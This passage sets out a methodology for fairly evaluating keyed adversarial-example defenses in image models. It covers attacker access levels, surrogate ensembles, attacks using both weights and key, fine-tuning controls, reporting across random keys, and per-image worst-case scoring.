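A fair test gives the attacker the complete method, the code and every setting except the random key. It also covers all four levels of access, because a defense can do well at one and fail completely at the next.

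| Attacker | What the test should include |
|---|---|
| Base-only | Attacks designed to survive fine-tuning, as well as ordinary attacks on the base |
| Surrogate-training | Copies with many different keys, attacked together, plus adversarially trained and unrelated public models |
| Querying | Attacks that start from a surrogate and average out any randomness, with the number of queries reported |
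| Weight-reading | Attacks with the private weights but no key, and then with both |

To simulate an attacker who trains surrogates, testers should keep adding copies until the attack stops improving, and should craft each input to work on all of them. PGP-Guard's key-guessing test instead tried its ten guesses one at a time. The result with one adversarially trained network shows that trying different kinds of surrogate matters as much as adding copies.

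Even when a defense depends on secrecy, testing it against an attacker who has both the weights and the key helps to explain the other results. If this attack succeeds and the weaker ones fail, the model is fragile and its protection comes from the secret. If even this attack fails, either the model is robust in general or the attack is faulty. Testers can tell which by allowing larger and larger perturbations, because an attack that still fails when it can change the image completely must be faulty.

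The test also needs a control, which many decoupling studies lack. Testers should fine-tune the same base on the same data without the defense and attack it the same way. Otherwise, they can't tell how much of the protection came from the defense rather than from fine-tuning. For a keyed defense, they should repeat the whole experiment with several random keys and report the worst result as well as the average, since an owner will have only one key and it might protect poorly.

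Finally, the score should reflect an attacker who can try more than one method. Suppose two attacks each fool the model on 30 of 100 images, with no overlap. The model has 70 percent accuracy under either attack but only 40 percent against someone who tries both. Athalye and colleagues recommend scoring each image by the attack that works best on it. In Rusu and colleagues' tests of their own defense, accuracy was 44 percent against the best single version of the substitute attack, but 35 percent when an image counted as correct only if no version fooled the model on it.
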